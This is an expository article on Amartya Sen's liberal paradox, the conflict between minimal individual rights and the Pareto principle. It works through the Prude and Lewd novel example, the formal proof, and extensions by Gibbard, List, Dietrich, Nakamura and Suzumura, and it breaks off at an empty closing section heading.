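# Sen's liberal paradox: individual rights against the Pareto principle

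## Sen's theorem and its proof

The liberal paradox, or Sen's paradox, is a theorem in social choice theory, the field that studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common ranking or decision. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved it in 1970. Roughly, no rule for ranking social outcomes can always follow unanimous preferences and also let even two people each decide one private matter. The proof takes a few lines, and the long debate since then has been about which of its premises to give up.

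### The single copy of a novel

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, illustrated the result with one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude thinks it indecent and would prefer that nobody read it, but if somebody has to, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from knowing that Prude had to.

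| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Now try to rank the three outcomes for the two of them together, as a liberal might.

1. Compare "Prude reads" with "nobody reads". Lewd has no book in either case, so the only difference is what Prude does with his own time, and a liberal leaves that to Prude. Prude would rather not read. So "nobody reads" goes above "Prude reads".
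2. Compare "Lewd reads" with "nobody reads". By the same reasoning this is Lewd's business, and Lewd wants to read. So "Lewd reads" goes above "nobody reads".
3. Compare "Prude reads" with "Lewd reads". Here both men agree: each prefers that Prude be the reader. So "Prude reads" goes above "Lewd reads".

Together, these rankings form a cycle, with "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". If Lewd reads the book, both of them would rather Prude had it. If Prude reads it, he is reading something he had a right to refuse. If nobody reads it, Lewd loses a book he had a right to read.

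The paradox remains even if there are two copies of the book. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, notes that the original example ties the two men's affairs together, since at most one of them can read. A second copy adds a fourth outcome, "both read", and Prude (who would rather not read, given that Lewd is reading anyway) has the right to put "only Lewd reads" above it. The other three outcomes still form a cycle, so each of the four has another ranked above it. Allan Gibbard later built a case in which each person chooses only the colour of his own walls.

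### The terms

A *social state* is a complete description of what happens to everyone, including private matters such as who reads which book. "Prude reads" is shorthand for a whole state that differs from "nobody reads" in only one respect. The letters $x, y, z, w$ stand for states, and the people are numbered from 1 to $n$. The notation $x \succ_i y$ means that person $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, and $x \succ y$ means that society ranks $x$ above $y$.

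A *preference profile* is a list

$$(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n)$$

with one ranking of all the social states for each person. The table above is a profile for a society of two. Each person's own ranking has to be orderly: it covers every pair of states, perhaps with ties, and anyone who puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$.

A *social decision function* is a rule $f$ that turns each profile into a social ranking $R$, where $x R y$ means that society ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. The ranking has to leave a best state in every finite, non-empty set of states $X$:

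$$\text{for some } x \in X, \quad x R y \ \text{ for all } y \in X$$

The rule may produce ties, and its ranking need not be transitive, as long as there is always a best alternative to choose.

*Unrestricted domain* requires $f$ to work for every logically possible profile. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rankings a person could have, the domain of $f$ is $\mathcal{R}^n$. This includes profiles in which people's preferences are spiteful, silly or nosy.

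The *Pareto principle* takes its name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In its weak form, if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, society must rank $x$ above $y$:

$$(x \succ_i y \text{ for every } i) \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y$$

The Pareto principle also has a strong form, which ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever at least one person strictly prefers $x$ and nobody prefers $y$. Suppose a mother has ten dollars for two children who care only about their own money. Five dollars each ranks above two dollars each under both forms, since both children gain. Eight dollars for one and two for the other ranks above two dollars each only under the strong form, because one child gains and the other is indifferent. Sen's proof needs only the weak form, and its impossibility result covers the strong form too, because any rule that satisfies the strong form also satisfies the weak one.

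A person $i$ is *decisive* over two states $x$ and $y$ if society must rank them as $i$ does, whatever others prefer:

$$x \succ_i y \Rightarrow x \succ y \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \succ_i x \Rightarrow y \succ x$$

Prude is decisive over "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". He is not decisive over "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads".

*Minimal liberalism*, finally, is the condition that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states:

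$$\text{for some } i \neq j, \quad i \text{ is decisive over } \{x,y\} \text{ and } j \text{ over } \{z,w\}$$

where $x \neq y$ and $z \neq w$. Why two people and not one? With one, a dictator who decided everything would pass the test, and nobody would call that liberal. Sen also stated a fuller condition, which he called simply liberalism, on which every single person is decisive over some pair. Anything that satisfies the fuller condition satisfies the minimal one (as long as there are at least two people), so it is enough to show that the minimal one leads to trouble.

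The theorem, then: no social decision function with an unrestricted domain satisfies both the weak Pareto principle and minimal liberalism.

### The proof

Because the domain is unrestricted, one bad profile is enough. It doesn't have to be a likely one.

Take first the case in which the two people's pairs have nothing in common. Person 1 is decisive over $x$ and $y$, person 2 is decisive over $z$ and $w$, and all four states are different. Let their preferences be

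$$\text{Person 1:} \quad w \succ_1 x \succ_1 y \succ_1 z$$

$$\text{Person 2:} \quad y \succ_2 z \succ_2 w \succ_2 x$$

and if the society has other members, let them all share person 2's ranking. Four comparisons follow.

- Person 1 prefers $x$ to $y$ and is decisive over them, so $x \succ y$.
- Everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, so by the Pareto principle $y \succ z$.
- Person 2 prefers $z$ to $w$ and is decisive over them, so $z \succ w$.
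- Everyone prefers $w$ to $x$, so by the Pareto principle $w \succ x$.

That gives

$$x \succ y \succ z \succ w \succ x$$

and each of the four states has another above it. The set $\{x, y, z, w\}$ has no best member, which a social decision function is supposed to guarantee. So the rule was not a social decision function after all.

The two pairs may instead share one state. Suppose person 1 is decisive over $x$ and $y$, and person 2 over $x$ and $z$. Person 1 ranks the states $x, y, z$, and everyone else ranks them $y, z, x$. Person 1's right gives $x \succ y$, unanimity gives $y \succ z$, and person 2's right gives $z \succ x$. The example of the novel has this form, with "nobody reads" as $x$, "Prude reads" as $y$ and "Lewd reads" as $z$.

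In the remaining case, both people are decisive over the same pair, $x$ and $y$. If they disagree about it, society would have to rank $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $x$, which is a contradiction even without the Pareto principle.

*Theory Sen*, a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step, has seven cases because it treats separately each way in which the members of the two pairs can coincide. In each case, the preferences of the two decisive people determine some of the social rankings, and unanimous preferences determine any others needed to complete a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in majority voting in the eighteenth century, where one majority can favour A over B, another B over C, and a third C over A.

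The proof uses only half of each person's right. Prude needs the power to keep "nobody reads" above "Prude reads" when he would rather not read, but the proof would still work if society could ignore him when he wanted to read. Geist (2009), in lecture slides that share the title of Sen's paper, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, turns this into a weaker condition. One person can make society rank $x$ above $y$ when he prefers $x$, another can do the same for $z$ over $w$, and neither needs any power in the other direction. The states $x$ and $z$ must differ, and so must $y$ and $w$. Otherwise both people might be raising the same state or lowering the same state, and their rights need not conflict. A right to refuse a book and a right to read one are therefore enough for the impossibility, even if each runs in only one direction.

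### What Sen assumes and what he leaves out

Many impossibility results in this field require the social ranking to be *transitive*: if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for society, and $y$ is at least as good as $z$, then $x$ must be at least as good as $z$. A sceptic can always reply that society is not a person, so its ranking need not be transitive. Sen doesn't require transitivity. In a passage that *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* quotes, he asks for "merely the existence of a best alternative in each choice situation".

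When every pair of states has a ranking or a tie, that amounts to ruling out cycles, in which $x$ ranks above $y$, $y$ above $z$, and so on back to $x$. This is much weaker than transitivity. Suppose society ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, but treats $x$ and $z$ as equals. The ranking isn't transitive, but it has no cycle, and society can still choose $x$ from the three. Sen's theorem covers rules that produce such rankings.

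(The story of Prude and Lewd often comes with an extra step that hides this. Parikh's retelling has a planner who first notes that "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads", then concludes from consistency that "Lewd reads" beats "Prude reads", and only then finds that both men disagree. The middle step uses transitivity. One can skip it, because the three comparisons already form a circle.)

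Sen also imposes no separate condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that society's ranking of any two states depend only on how people rank those two. But his other conditions have a similar effect on the pairs they cover. If Prude is decisive over two states, for example, no other preference in the profile can affect how society ranks them.

*Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* argues that the cycles arise because rules that work in this way cannot distinguish transitive preferences from irrational cyclic ones. In the example of the novel, Prude's preference between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" never affects the social ranking, since that pair belongs to Lewd. If Prude reversed that preference alone, his own preferences would become cyclic, but the social ranking would not change. The same holds for Lewd and the pair that belongs to Prude.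 With both changes made, the two men have identical cyclic preferences, and society's cycle is a copy of theirs. This shows where the information that their actual preferences are consistent is lost, but it is a further question whether it makes the theorem less troubling, since Prude and Lewd are in fact consistent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Kenneth Arrow's earlier and more famous theorem shows that no procedure for deriving a social ordering can meet certain conditions on people's autonomy and the rationality of their preferences. *Theory Sen* also proves that Arrow's other conditions become consistent when only a best alternative is required. Sen's conditions remain inconsistent even then.

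### The theorem in terms of choice

A social ranking is different from a decision, so someone might hope to avoid the paradox by giving up the ranking and choosing an option without one.

Geist gives an example of such an escape. When offered only two states, society picks "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", as both men wish, "Lewd reads" over "nobody reads", as Lewd wishes, and "nobody reads" over "Prude reads", as Prude wishes. When offered all three, it picks, say, "Prude reads". This satisfies every condition as written, because Sen stated the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism for pairs of states, and society chooses from each pair as they require. Geist calls this cheating, with some justification, since Prude ends up reading the book even though "nobody reads" was available and the choice between the two was his.

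The repair is to restate the conditions for the choice that society makes from the full set of states. Write $C(S)$ for the states society may choose from the set $S$ of all states. The Pareto principle becomes

$$(x \succ_i y \text{ for every } i) \;\Rightarrow\; y \notin C(S)$$

and a person who is decisive over $x$ and $y$ can now have one of them struck off:

$$x \succ_i y \Rightarrow y \notin C(S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \succ_i x \Rightarrow x \notin C(S)$$

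If $x$ is available and either everyone prefers it to $y$ or the person entitled to decide between them does, society may not choose $y$. In the example of the novel, Prude rules out "Prude reads", Lewd rules out "nobody reads", and their shared preference rules out "Lewd reads", which leaves nothing to choose. The profile with four states also leaves nothing to choose. If there are further states, we can have everyone rank them at the bottom, so that unanimity rules them out too. Textbooks sometimes state the theorem in this form. For example, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states that with two or more people and more than two alternatives, no social choice function is both Pareto and liberal.

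A right here only rules states out and never requires society to choose one. Hermida-Rivera (2025) makes this point about Sen's condition in *The Implementability of Liberalism* and proposes a stronger condition. If a person is decisive over two states, the one he prefers must be among the chosen states and the other must not. This leads to a contradiction in the example of the novel even without the Pareto principle, because Lewd's right excludes "nobody reads" and Prude's right requires it. The stronger condition can hold when each person has a pair that overlaps with nobody else's. Hermida-Rivera proves that with at least three people, and at least twice as many outcomes as people, some rule of this kind has a matching game whose equilibria yield exactly the chosen outcomes. But he uses the condition in place of the Pareto principle. If the principle is restored, the two rights in the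 profile with four states require $x$ and $z$ to be chosen, while unanimous preference rules both out.

### Why the condition looked weak, and what Sen concluded

Sen started from a familiar complaint about majority rule, that it can override choices that should be left to the individual. If you want your walls pink, society should let you have them pink, other things being equal, even if most people would prefer them white. Likewise, you should decide whether to sleep on your back or on your belly, whatever your neighbours prefer. In his abstract, Sen says that he formalises this idea in "an extremely weak form".

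Minimal liberalism is a weak condition. Someone who believes in personal liberty would normally want it for everybody and over many things, but the condition guarantees it to only two people, over one pair of social states each. A social state is a complete description of the world, so the choice between sleeping on your back and sleeping on your belly corresponds to a vast number of pairs, one for every way the rest of the world might be. As Geist notes, the condition lets you decide just one of them. This weakness makes the theorem stronger, since any more generous idea of liberty that includes the condition leads to the same conflict. Hermida-Rivera similarly describes the condition as a minimal consequence of liberal values, not a full account of them.

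The condition may not be as weak as it looks. It does not limit the pair over which you are decisive to private matters, so the pair could concern the colour of your walls or the outcome of a war. Sen used examples to show which pairs he had in mind. Where to draw the line is a separate problem, and John Stuart Mill's harm principle is the best-known attempt to solve it. Although the condition covers few pairs, the decisive person gets his way on them in every profile, whatever his reasons and whatever he might have gained by giving in.

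A right can conflict with a unanimous preference only if there are at least three states to choose from. With only two, the person who is decisive over the pair is among those who agree, so following the unanimous preference also respects that person's right. In the example, Prude and Lewd agree about which of them should have the book, and neither has a right over that pair. Their rights concern other pairs, and no choice among the three states respects both rights and the preference they share.

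Sen concluded that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Economists tend to treat the principle as almost beyond question, and many had thought of it as an expression of individual liberty. Sen argued that anyone who takes it seriously will have trouble holding even very mild liberal values consistently, and that anyone who holds such values may have to stop insisting on Pareto optimality, the requirement that society never settle for a state when everyone prefers another available one. He thought the principle can have deeply illiberal consequences when there are more than two alternatives. He also suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices, which would keep profiles like that of Prude and Lewd from arising.

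### The premises one could reject

The proof is valid, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give something up. There are five candidates.

- Unrestricted domain. Had Prude preferred that Lewd read the book rather than himself, the two would not have agreed on that pair, and "Lewd reads" would come out on top with no cycle. One could therefore ask for a rule that works only for less troublesome profiles. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) counts this among the standard escape routes. Geist finds it hard to motivate, given how small an example is enough to cause the trouble.
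- The weak Pareto principle. Without it, society can follow the two rights and stop there. "Lewd reads" then beats "nobody reads", which beats "Prude reads", and Lewd gets the book although both men would rather Prude had it.
- Minimal liberalism. Suppose society ranks one state above another only when somebody favours it and nobody objects, and calls everything else a tie. Such a rule works for every profile and respects unanimity. In the case of the novel it rejects "Lewd reads" and leaves the other two outcomes level at the top, but no one is decisive over anything. A milder option is to keep the rights and let them lapse in certain circumstances, for instance when their holders would do better to give them up.
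- The demand for a best state. One can accept a social ranking that goes round in circles and choose pair by pair. The only argument for this that Geist finds in Sen is that the other three conditions may be too attractive to part with, and the conflict returns as soon as one restates them for choices from the full set.
- The translation of rights into rankings. In Sen's framework, Prude's right to leave the book alone is a constraint on how society ranks two complete states of the world. One could hold instead that it is a limit on what other people may do to Prude, or a list of things that Prude may do, and that no ranking of social states follows from it.

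## Gibbard's paradox and the wider versions of the theorem

Sen's condition gives at least two people a right over one pair of states each. An ordinary right covers more pairs. Your right to choose the colour of your walls, for example, applies whether your neighbour's walls are white or yellow. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard therefore gave each person a right over every pair of states that differ only in that person's private matter. Rights this broad can contradict one another even without the Pareto principle.

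### The wall-colour cycle

Anna and Ben can each paint the walls of their own bedroom white or yellow. Nothing else varies, so there are four social states.

| State | Anna's walls | Ben's walls |
|---|---|---|
| ww | white | white |
| wy | white | yellow |
| yw | yellow | white |
| yy | yellow | yellow |

Anna wants her walls to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to differ from hers. So Anna ranks ww and yy above wy and yw, and Ben ranks wy and yw above ww and yy.

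The states ww and yw differ only in Anna's walls, and so do wy and yy, so Anna is decisive over both pairs. Ben is decisive over ww and wy, and over yw and yy. Now go through the four pairs:

- If Ben's walls are white, Anna wants white too, so ww ≻ yw.
- If Anna's walls are yellow, Ben wants white, so yw ≻ yy.
- If Ben's walls are yellow, Anna wants yellow too, so yy ≻ wy.
- If Anna's walls are white, Ben wants yellow, so wy ≻ ww.

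That gives

$$ww \succ yw \succ yy \succ wy \succ ww$$

and society has no best state to choose. No step appeals to a unanimous preference, and none could, because wherever Anna prefers one state to another, Ben prefers the opposite. Someone who hoped to settle Sen's paradox by giving up the Pareto principle would still have this one to deal with.

A chapter in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), first published in 1978, sets out exactly when rights conflict in this way. We can draw a line between two states whenever somebody has a right over that pair. Suzumura calls the assignment of rights incoherent if the lines form a closed loop that doesn't belong entirely to one person. Michael Farrell and Gibbard showed that an incoherent assignment conflicts with an unrestricted domain by itself, whereas under a coherent one there is always a social ranking that respects every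 right. Prude's line and Lewd's line meet at "nobody reads" but don't form a loop, so their rights are coherent. This is why Sen needs the Pareto principle, which supplies the third side of the triangle. Anna's and Ben's lines form a square, so their rights are incoherent.

Deleting one side of the square would restore coherence. Anna could, for example, have the right to choose her colour when Ben's walls are white, but not when they are yellow. It's hard to imagine anyone wanting such a right, or a good reason to delete that side rather than one of the other three.

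### Conditional and unconditional preferences

Gibbard's repair was to keep the rights but let only *unconditional* preferences bind society. Anna's preference for white over yellow is unconditional if she has it whatever happens outside her own sphere, and *conditional* if it depends on something else, such as the colour Ben picks.

To state this exactly, Suzumura writes a social state as a list

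$$x = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

in which $x_i$ is the private feature of person $i$ (the colour of Anna's walls, say) and $x_0$ covers everything impersonal. Let $z$ stand for a way of filling in every entry except $i$'s, and $(x_i; z)$ for the complete state that results. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in $i$'s entry, the condition requires that

$$(x_i; z) \succ_i (y_i; z) \ \text{ for every } z \;\Rightarrow\; y \notin C(S) \ \text{ whenever } x \in S$$

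where $C(S)$ is, as before, the set of states that society may choose from $S$.

This removes the cycle in the matching case. Anna prefers white if Ben has white and yellow if Ben has yellow, so her preference is conditional and does not bind anyone. The same is true of Ben's preference.

It also removes every other cycle of this kind. Suppose unconditional preferences formed a loop of states, each ranked above the next, and at least one step belonged to Anna. Her walls change colour only at her own steps, each time to a colour she likes less, whatever is happening elsewhere. But when the loop closes, her walls must be back to their original colour, so her preferences would have to be cyclic, and we assumed that they aren't. Suzumura proves this for any number of people and any profile.

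This repair leaves many preferences unprotected, though. The entries in $z$ include the impersonal features of the world, so a preference that varies with the weather is conditional too. Someone who wants to carry an umbrella when it rains, and to leave it at home when it doesn't, has no protected preference about umbrellas. Nor is Anna protected against a society that paints her walls to clash with Ben's. Suzumura quotes Gibbard as saying that Sen's kind of right gives each person a strong voice on a single pair, while his own gives each person a voice on many pairs, though others may sometimes override it.

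Even these weaker rights conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose now that Anna simply likes white walls and Ben likes yellow ones, but each cares more about the other's walls than their own. Anna wants Ben's walls to be white, and Ben wants Anna's to be yellow.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | ww | yw | wy | yy |
| Ben | yy | yw | wy | ww |

Anna's preference for white on her own walls is unconditional, since she ranks ww above yw and wy above yy. Ben's preference for yellow on his is unconditional too, so both rights count. Anna's right rules out yw (because ww is available) and yy (because wy is), and Ben's right rules out ww. That leaves wy, in which each has the colour they prefer on their own walls. But Anna and Ben both prefer yw to wy, so the Pareto principle rules out wy, and no state remains.

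If we read "white" as not reading the novel and "yellow" as reading it, Anna and Ben turn into Prude and Lewd with a copy each. Gibbard proved the general result: no rule with an unrestricted domain satisfies both his repaired condition and the Pareto principle. (His own way out, which the discussion of waivers takes up, lets rights lapse when exercising them would leave their holders no better off.)

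### Rights of groups

In 1972, Raveendra Batra and Prasanta Pattanaik extended Sen's theorem from individual rights to group rights, which matters to anyone who thinks that a town, a church or a province should run its own affairs. A group is decisive over two social states if society must follow the group's preference whenever all its members prefer the same one. This power is modest, because a single dissenting member suspends it.

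Sen's paradox also arises when rights belong to groups instead of individuals. Suppose one town has authority over the choice between $x$ and $y$, and another over the choice between $z$ and $w$ (say, the opening hours of their libraries). Every resident of the first town ranks the states $w, x, y, z$, and everyone else ranks them $y, z, w, x$. These are the two rankings from Sen's proof with four states, so the same cycle follows, although more people must have meddlesome preferences.

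The argument does need the groups to have no member in common. Somebody who lived in both towns would have to hold all four of the preferences in the cycle, and nobody with an orderly ranking can do that. In fact, if one person belongs to every group that has a right, there is a rule that satisfies every condition: copy that person's ranking. This is hardly a liberal rule. And it isn't enough for the groups merely to overlap two at a time. Take three people and three committees, with people 1 and 2 deciding between $a$ and $b$, people 2 and 3 between $c$ and $d$, and people 1 and 3 between $e$ and $f$. Let the rankings be

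$$\text{Person 1:} \quad d \succ e \succ f \succ a \succ b \succ c$$

$$\text{Person 2:} \quad f \succ a \succ b \succ c \succ d \succ e$$

$$\text{Person 3:} \quad b \succ c \succ d \succ e \succ f \succ a$$

The committees require $a \succ b$, $c \succ d$ and $e \succ f$. Everyone agrees on $b \succ c$, $d \succ e$ and $f \succ a$. Together these rankings form a cycle through all six states, even though any two committees share a member.

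The Pareto principle is itself a group right, held by everyone together over every pair of states. Sen's theorem is then a conflict between this right and the rights of very small groups, which have authority over very few pairs.

### Republican freedom

Versions of the theorem with groups change who holds the right, while Christian List asked what happens if we start from a different idea of freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A servant with an easygoing master may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free in this sense because the master could stop him whenever he chose. Pettit suggested in 2001 that this idea of freedom resembles Sen's idea of a decisive preference.

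List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* formalises republican freedom and shows that it is very similar to the freedom in Sen's minimal liberalism. Republican freedom is therefore also inconsistent with an unrestricted domain and the weak Pareto principle.

List argues that the republican has fewer ways to avoid the paradox. A liberal can restrict the domain to less troublesome preferences, but this is much more awkward for a republican. If Lewd can read his book only so long as Prude's preferences stay harmless, then Lewd depends on Prude's goodwill, as the servant depends on his master's. Freedom from domination is supposed to survive when other people's attitudes change for the worse, but a restricted domain excludes the profiles in which they have.

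### Collective judgments

Franz Dietrich and List extended the problem from groups that rank options to groups that judge which propositions are true. A committee or a panel of experts often forms a joint view on several connected propositions, and it may let particular members settle the propositions they know most about, or the ones that affect them most. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2004) shows that, under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more individuals or subgroups is inconsistent with the *unanimity principle*, which requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept.

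Suppose a panel is assessing a new drug. A pharmacologist has the last word on whether the drug reaches the liver, and a toxicologist has the last word on whether it would damage the liver if it got there.

| | It reaches the liver | If it does, it causes damage | It causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacologist | yes | no | no |
| Toxicologist | no | yes | no |
| Panel | yes | yes | no |

Each expert has a consistent view, but the panel accepts three claims that cannot all be true. It accepts the pharmacologist's judgment that the drug reaches the liver, the toxicologist's judgment that the drug causes damage if it gets there, and the experts' unanimous judgment that the drug causes no damage.

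This setting includes Sen's as a special case if we treat "$x$ is better than $y$" as a proposition. The requirement that a ranking contain no cycles then becomes a logical connection between such propositions, like the one between the three columns of the table. The liberal paradox can therefore arise wherever different people settle some of a set of logically connected questions and everyone together settles another, whether or not the questions concern welfare, or books and bedrooms.

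Dietrich and List also identify conditions under which the conflict goes away. The rights may be disconnected, so that the answer to one person's question has no bearing on the answer to the other's. People may also be agnostic about whatever falls within someone else's right, or defer to the person who holds it. If the pharmacologist deferred to the toxicologist about liver damage, she would have to conclude that the drug is harmful, and the unanimous "no" in the last column would disappear. Such deference seems reasonable among experts, who have evidence that the other members lack. It is harder to expect of Prude, who knows that Lewd wants to read the book and disapproves anyway.

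Frederik Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, extended the paradox from yes-or-no judgments to groups that combine probabilities. Suppose one expert has authority over the probability of rain and another over the probability of wind. The first gives rain a probability of 0.8 and wind 0.1, the second gives rain 0.1 and wind 0.8, and both put the probability of rain and wind together at 0.05. If the group follows each expert on her own subject, the probability of both must be at least $0.8 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, which contradicts the 0.05 on which the experts agree.

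### Different descriptions of the same states

Gibbard's condition relies on a list of features in which everyone can see which entries are Anna's and which are Ben's. Hun Chung extended the problem to people who describe the same states differently. This causes trouble even in a simple case where two states differ only in whether Anna plays the piano at night. In Anna's description, the only entry that differs is what she does in her own living room, while in Ben's it is how well he sleeps.

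If each person has a right over any two states that differ only in that person's private matter, *as that person describes it*, then Anna and Ben both have a right over this pair. Since Anna wants to play and Ben wants to sleep, society has to rank each state above the other, which is impossible even without the Pareto principle.

Unconditional preferences don't help here. Anna may want to play, and Ben may want quiet, whatever else is going on. The argument that unconditional preferences never form a loop assumed that Anna's entry changes only at Anna's steps, which is true only if everybody uses the same list. Society could adopt an official list, but then somebody would have to decide whether playing the piano at night belongs under music or under sleep.

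### Private risks and different beliefs

People can also agree on what the states are but disagree about how likely they are. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who ranks uncertain prospects on behalf of people with different beliefs. His framework includes a condition called Liberalism, which he traces to Sen. This condition follows from his version of the Pareto principle, so his theorem is not a conflict between liberty and unanimity.

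The condition applies to prospects that matter to only one person, with everybody else indifferent between all their possible outcomes (Nakamura's example is the colour of a person's shirts). If that person thinks one such prospect is at least as good as another, the planner must think so too. Sen's condition lets a person decide whatever others prefer, whereas this one applies only when nobody else has a preference, so it does not cover the case of Prude and Lewd.

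But there is still an impossibility. Suppose that Anna thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent, that Ben thinks it is 50 per cent, and that we measure each person's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. Anna can have a prospect worth 1 to her if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, or a certain 0.58. She takes the chance, since it is worth 0.6 to her. Nobody else cares, so the planner has to approve. If Anna's satisfaction counts for anything at all, the planner must put the chance of rain at 58 per cent or more.
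2. Ben can have a similar prospect or a certain 0.52. He takes the certain 0.52. Again the planner has to approve, and if Ben's satisfaction counts for anything, the planner must put the chance of rain at 52 per cent or less.

No planner can do both. The only way to keep approving is to let one person's satisfaction count for nothing.

Economists already knew that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when people with different beliefs maximise expected utility, as in this example. One natural response is to let people be vague about their probabilities. Eric Danan and colleagues did this in 2016, with people who consider a whole set of probability distributions, and found that the planner can give everyone some weight if the sets overlap. Nakamura goes further and lets plausibility come in degrees. A person weakly prefers prospect $f$ to prospect $g$ if

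$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(p) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad \text{for every distribution } p$$

where $s$ ranges over the ways the world might turn out, $u$ measures satisfaction and $c(p)$ is zero for the distributions that the person finds most plausible. The larger $c(p)$ is, the easier the inequality is to satisfy, so an implausible distribution can seldom block a preference.

He assumes that for each person there are two outcomes that only that person cares about, and then proves that the planner's $u_0$ and $c_0$ must satisfy

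$$u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_0(p) \ge \max_i \alpha_i c_i(p)$$

with no weight $\alpha_i$ below zero. The planner's $c_0$ has to be zero for some distribution. At that distribution, $c_i$ must also be zero for every person whose weight is positive. So unless there is a distribution that everyone regards as *most* plausible, somebody's weight is zero. Mere overlap is no longer enough, and people whose beliefs are almost the same can still make it impossible to count them all.

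Nakamura also shows that the same formulas follow if we replace the full Pareto principle with Liberalism and unanimity about riskless outcomes. These conditions require much less of the planner, who no longer has to follow unanimous preferences about uncertain prospects in general, only each person's preferences about their own prospects. The planner still can't give everyone weight.

His Liberalism gives the person whose weight is zero a rather thin right, since society can respect it while being indifferent to everything that person wants. The planner regards all of that person's private prospects as equally good, and a tie satisfies the condition because it requires only "at least as good". Sen's condition is strict and would not allow this.

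### Adding comparisons of well-being

In Sen's framework, society knows how each person ranks the states but not who is badly off in them. Arrow's theorem has a similar restriction, and allowing comparisons between people is a well-known way to avoid its impossibility result. Sen doubted that such comparisons would do much to resolve the liberal paradox, and Jerry Kelly proved a result, which he called the impossibility of a just liberal, that seemed to support Sen's view.

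Kelly let a right lapse whenever exercising it would be unjust. Kelly counted one state as more just than another if we can pair each position in the first with a position in the second so that no position in the first is worse than its partner and at least one is better. Most pairs of states cannot be compared in this way, so the rights seldom lapse and the conflict remains.

Suzumura obtained a consistent rule by using a comparison that always gives an answer. He ranks states by the position of the worst-off person in each, and a person's right to have $x$ above $y$ lapses if $y$ is at least as good as $x$ by that standard. He applies the rule to the four-state profile from Sen's proof, where person 1 ranks $w, x, y, z$ and person 2 ranks $y, z, w, x$. Suppose person 2 has a disability and is worse off than person 1 in every state. The Pareto principle rules out $x$ and $z$. Person 2's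 right to $z$ over $w$ rules out $w$, and it does not lapse because he is the worst off and prefers $z$. Person 1's right to $x$ over $y$ lapses because person 2 is better off in $y$, so society chooses $y$.

Suzumura's solution severely limits rights. A right lapses even when the two states are equally good for the worst off, so it counts only when exercising it makes the worst position better. A comfortable person therefore has no protected choice of wall colour if the choice makes no difference to anyone badly off. Suzumura also has to assume that everybody agrees about who is worse off than whom. He is right that comparisons of well-being can restore consistency, but it's doubtful that they preserve liberty.

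### Which ways out remain

Giving up the Pareto principle is the most effective solution for the versions that resemble Sen's own. When the rights of individuals or groups are coherent, society can respect all of them if it is willing to override unanimous preferences. The same holds for Gibbard's unconditional preferences. But giving up the principle doesn't help with Anna's and Ben's matching walls, or the piano, where the rights conflict with each other even without it. In Nakamura's setting, dropping most of the Pareto principle doesn't help the planner either.

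Restricting the domain resolves almost every version of the paradox, but each version needs a different restriction, and List's republicans cannot easily accept any of them. Peter Hammond's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights* gives conditions that are close to both necessary and sufficient. The rights must concern separate components of the social state, such as the colours of different people's walls, and each person must be indifferent to how others use their rights. If Anna doesn't care about Ben's walls, her preference about her own is unconditional, and she has nothing to gain from a unanimous agreement to swap colours. Hammond's conditions would not help Nakamura's planner, because Anna and Ben are already indifferent to each other's prospects in that example and disagree only about the rain.

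Requiring less of the social ranking doesn't help much. None of the cycles depends on transitivity, and Nakamura even lets the planner leave some prospects unranked. An inconsistent verdict about a drug is also harder to accept than a cyclic social ranking.

All these results keep the assumption that a right determines what society should conclude, whether the conclusion is a ranking, a choice or a judgment. Someone who thinks Anna's right is simply a permission to pick up a brush and paint can accept all these proofs and still deny that they are about rights.

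## Sen's answer: the Pareto principle must sometimes give way

Sen kept the rights and rejected the Pareto principle only as a rule without exceptions. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang quotes Sen's conclusion in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". On the same page, Sen grants that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. If everyone in a village wants the well repaired, he does not object to repairing it. He objects to following unanimous preferences of a particular kind, and to identify them he has to look at why people prefer what they do.

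### Agreement for opposite reasons

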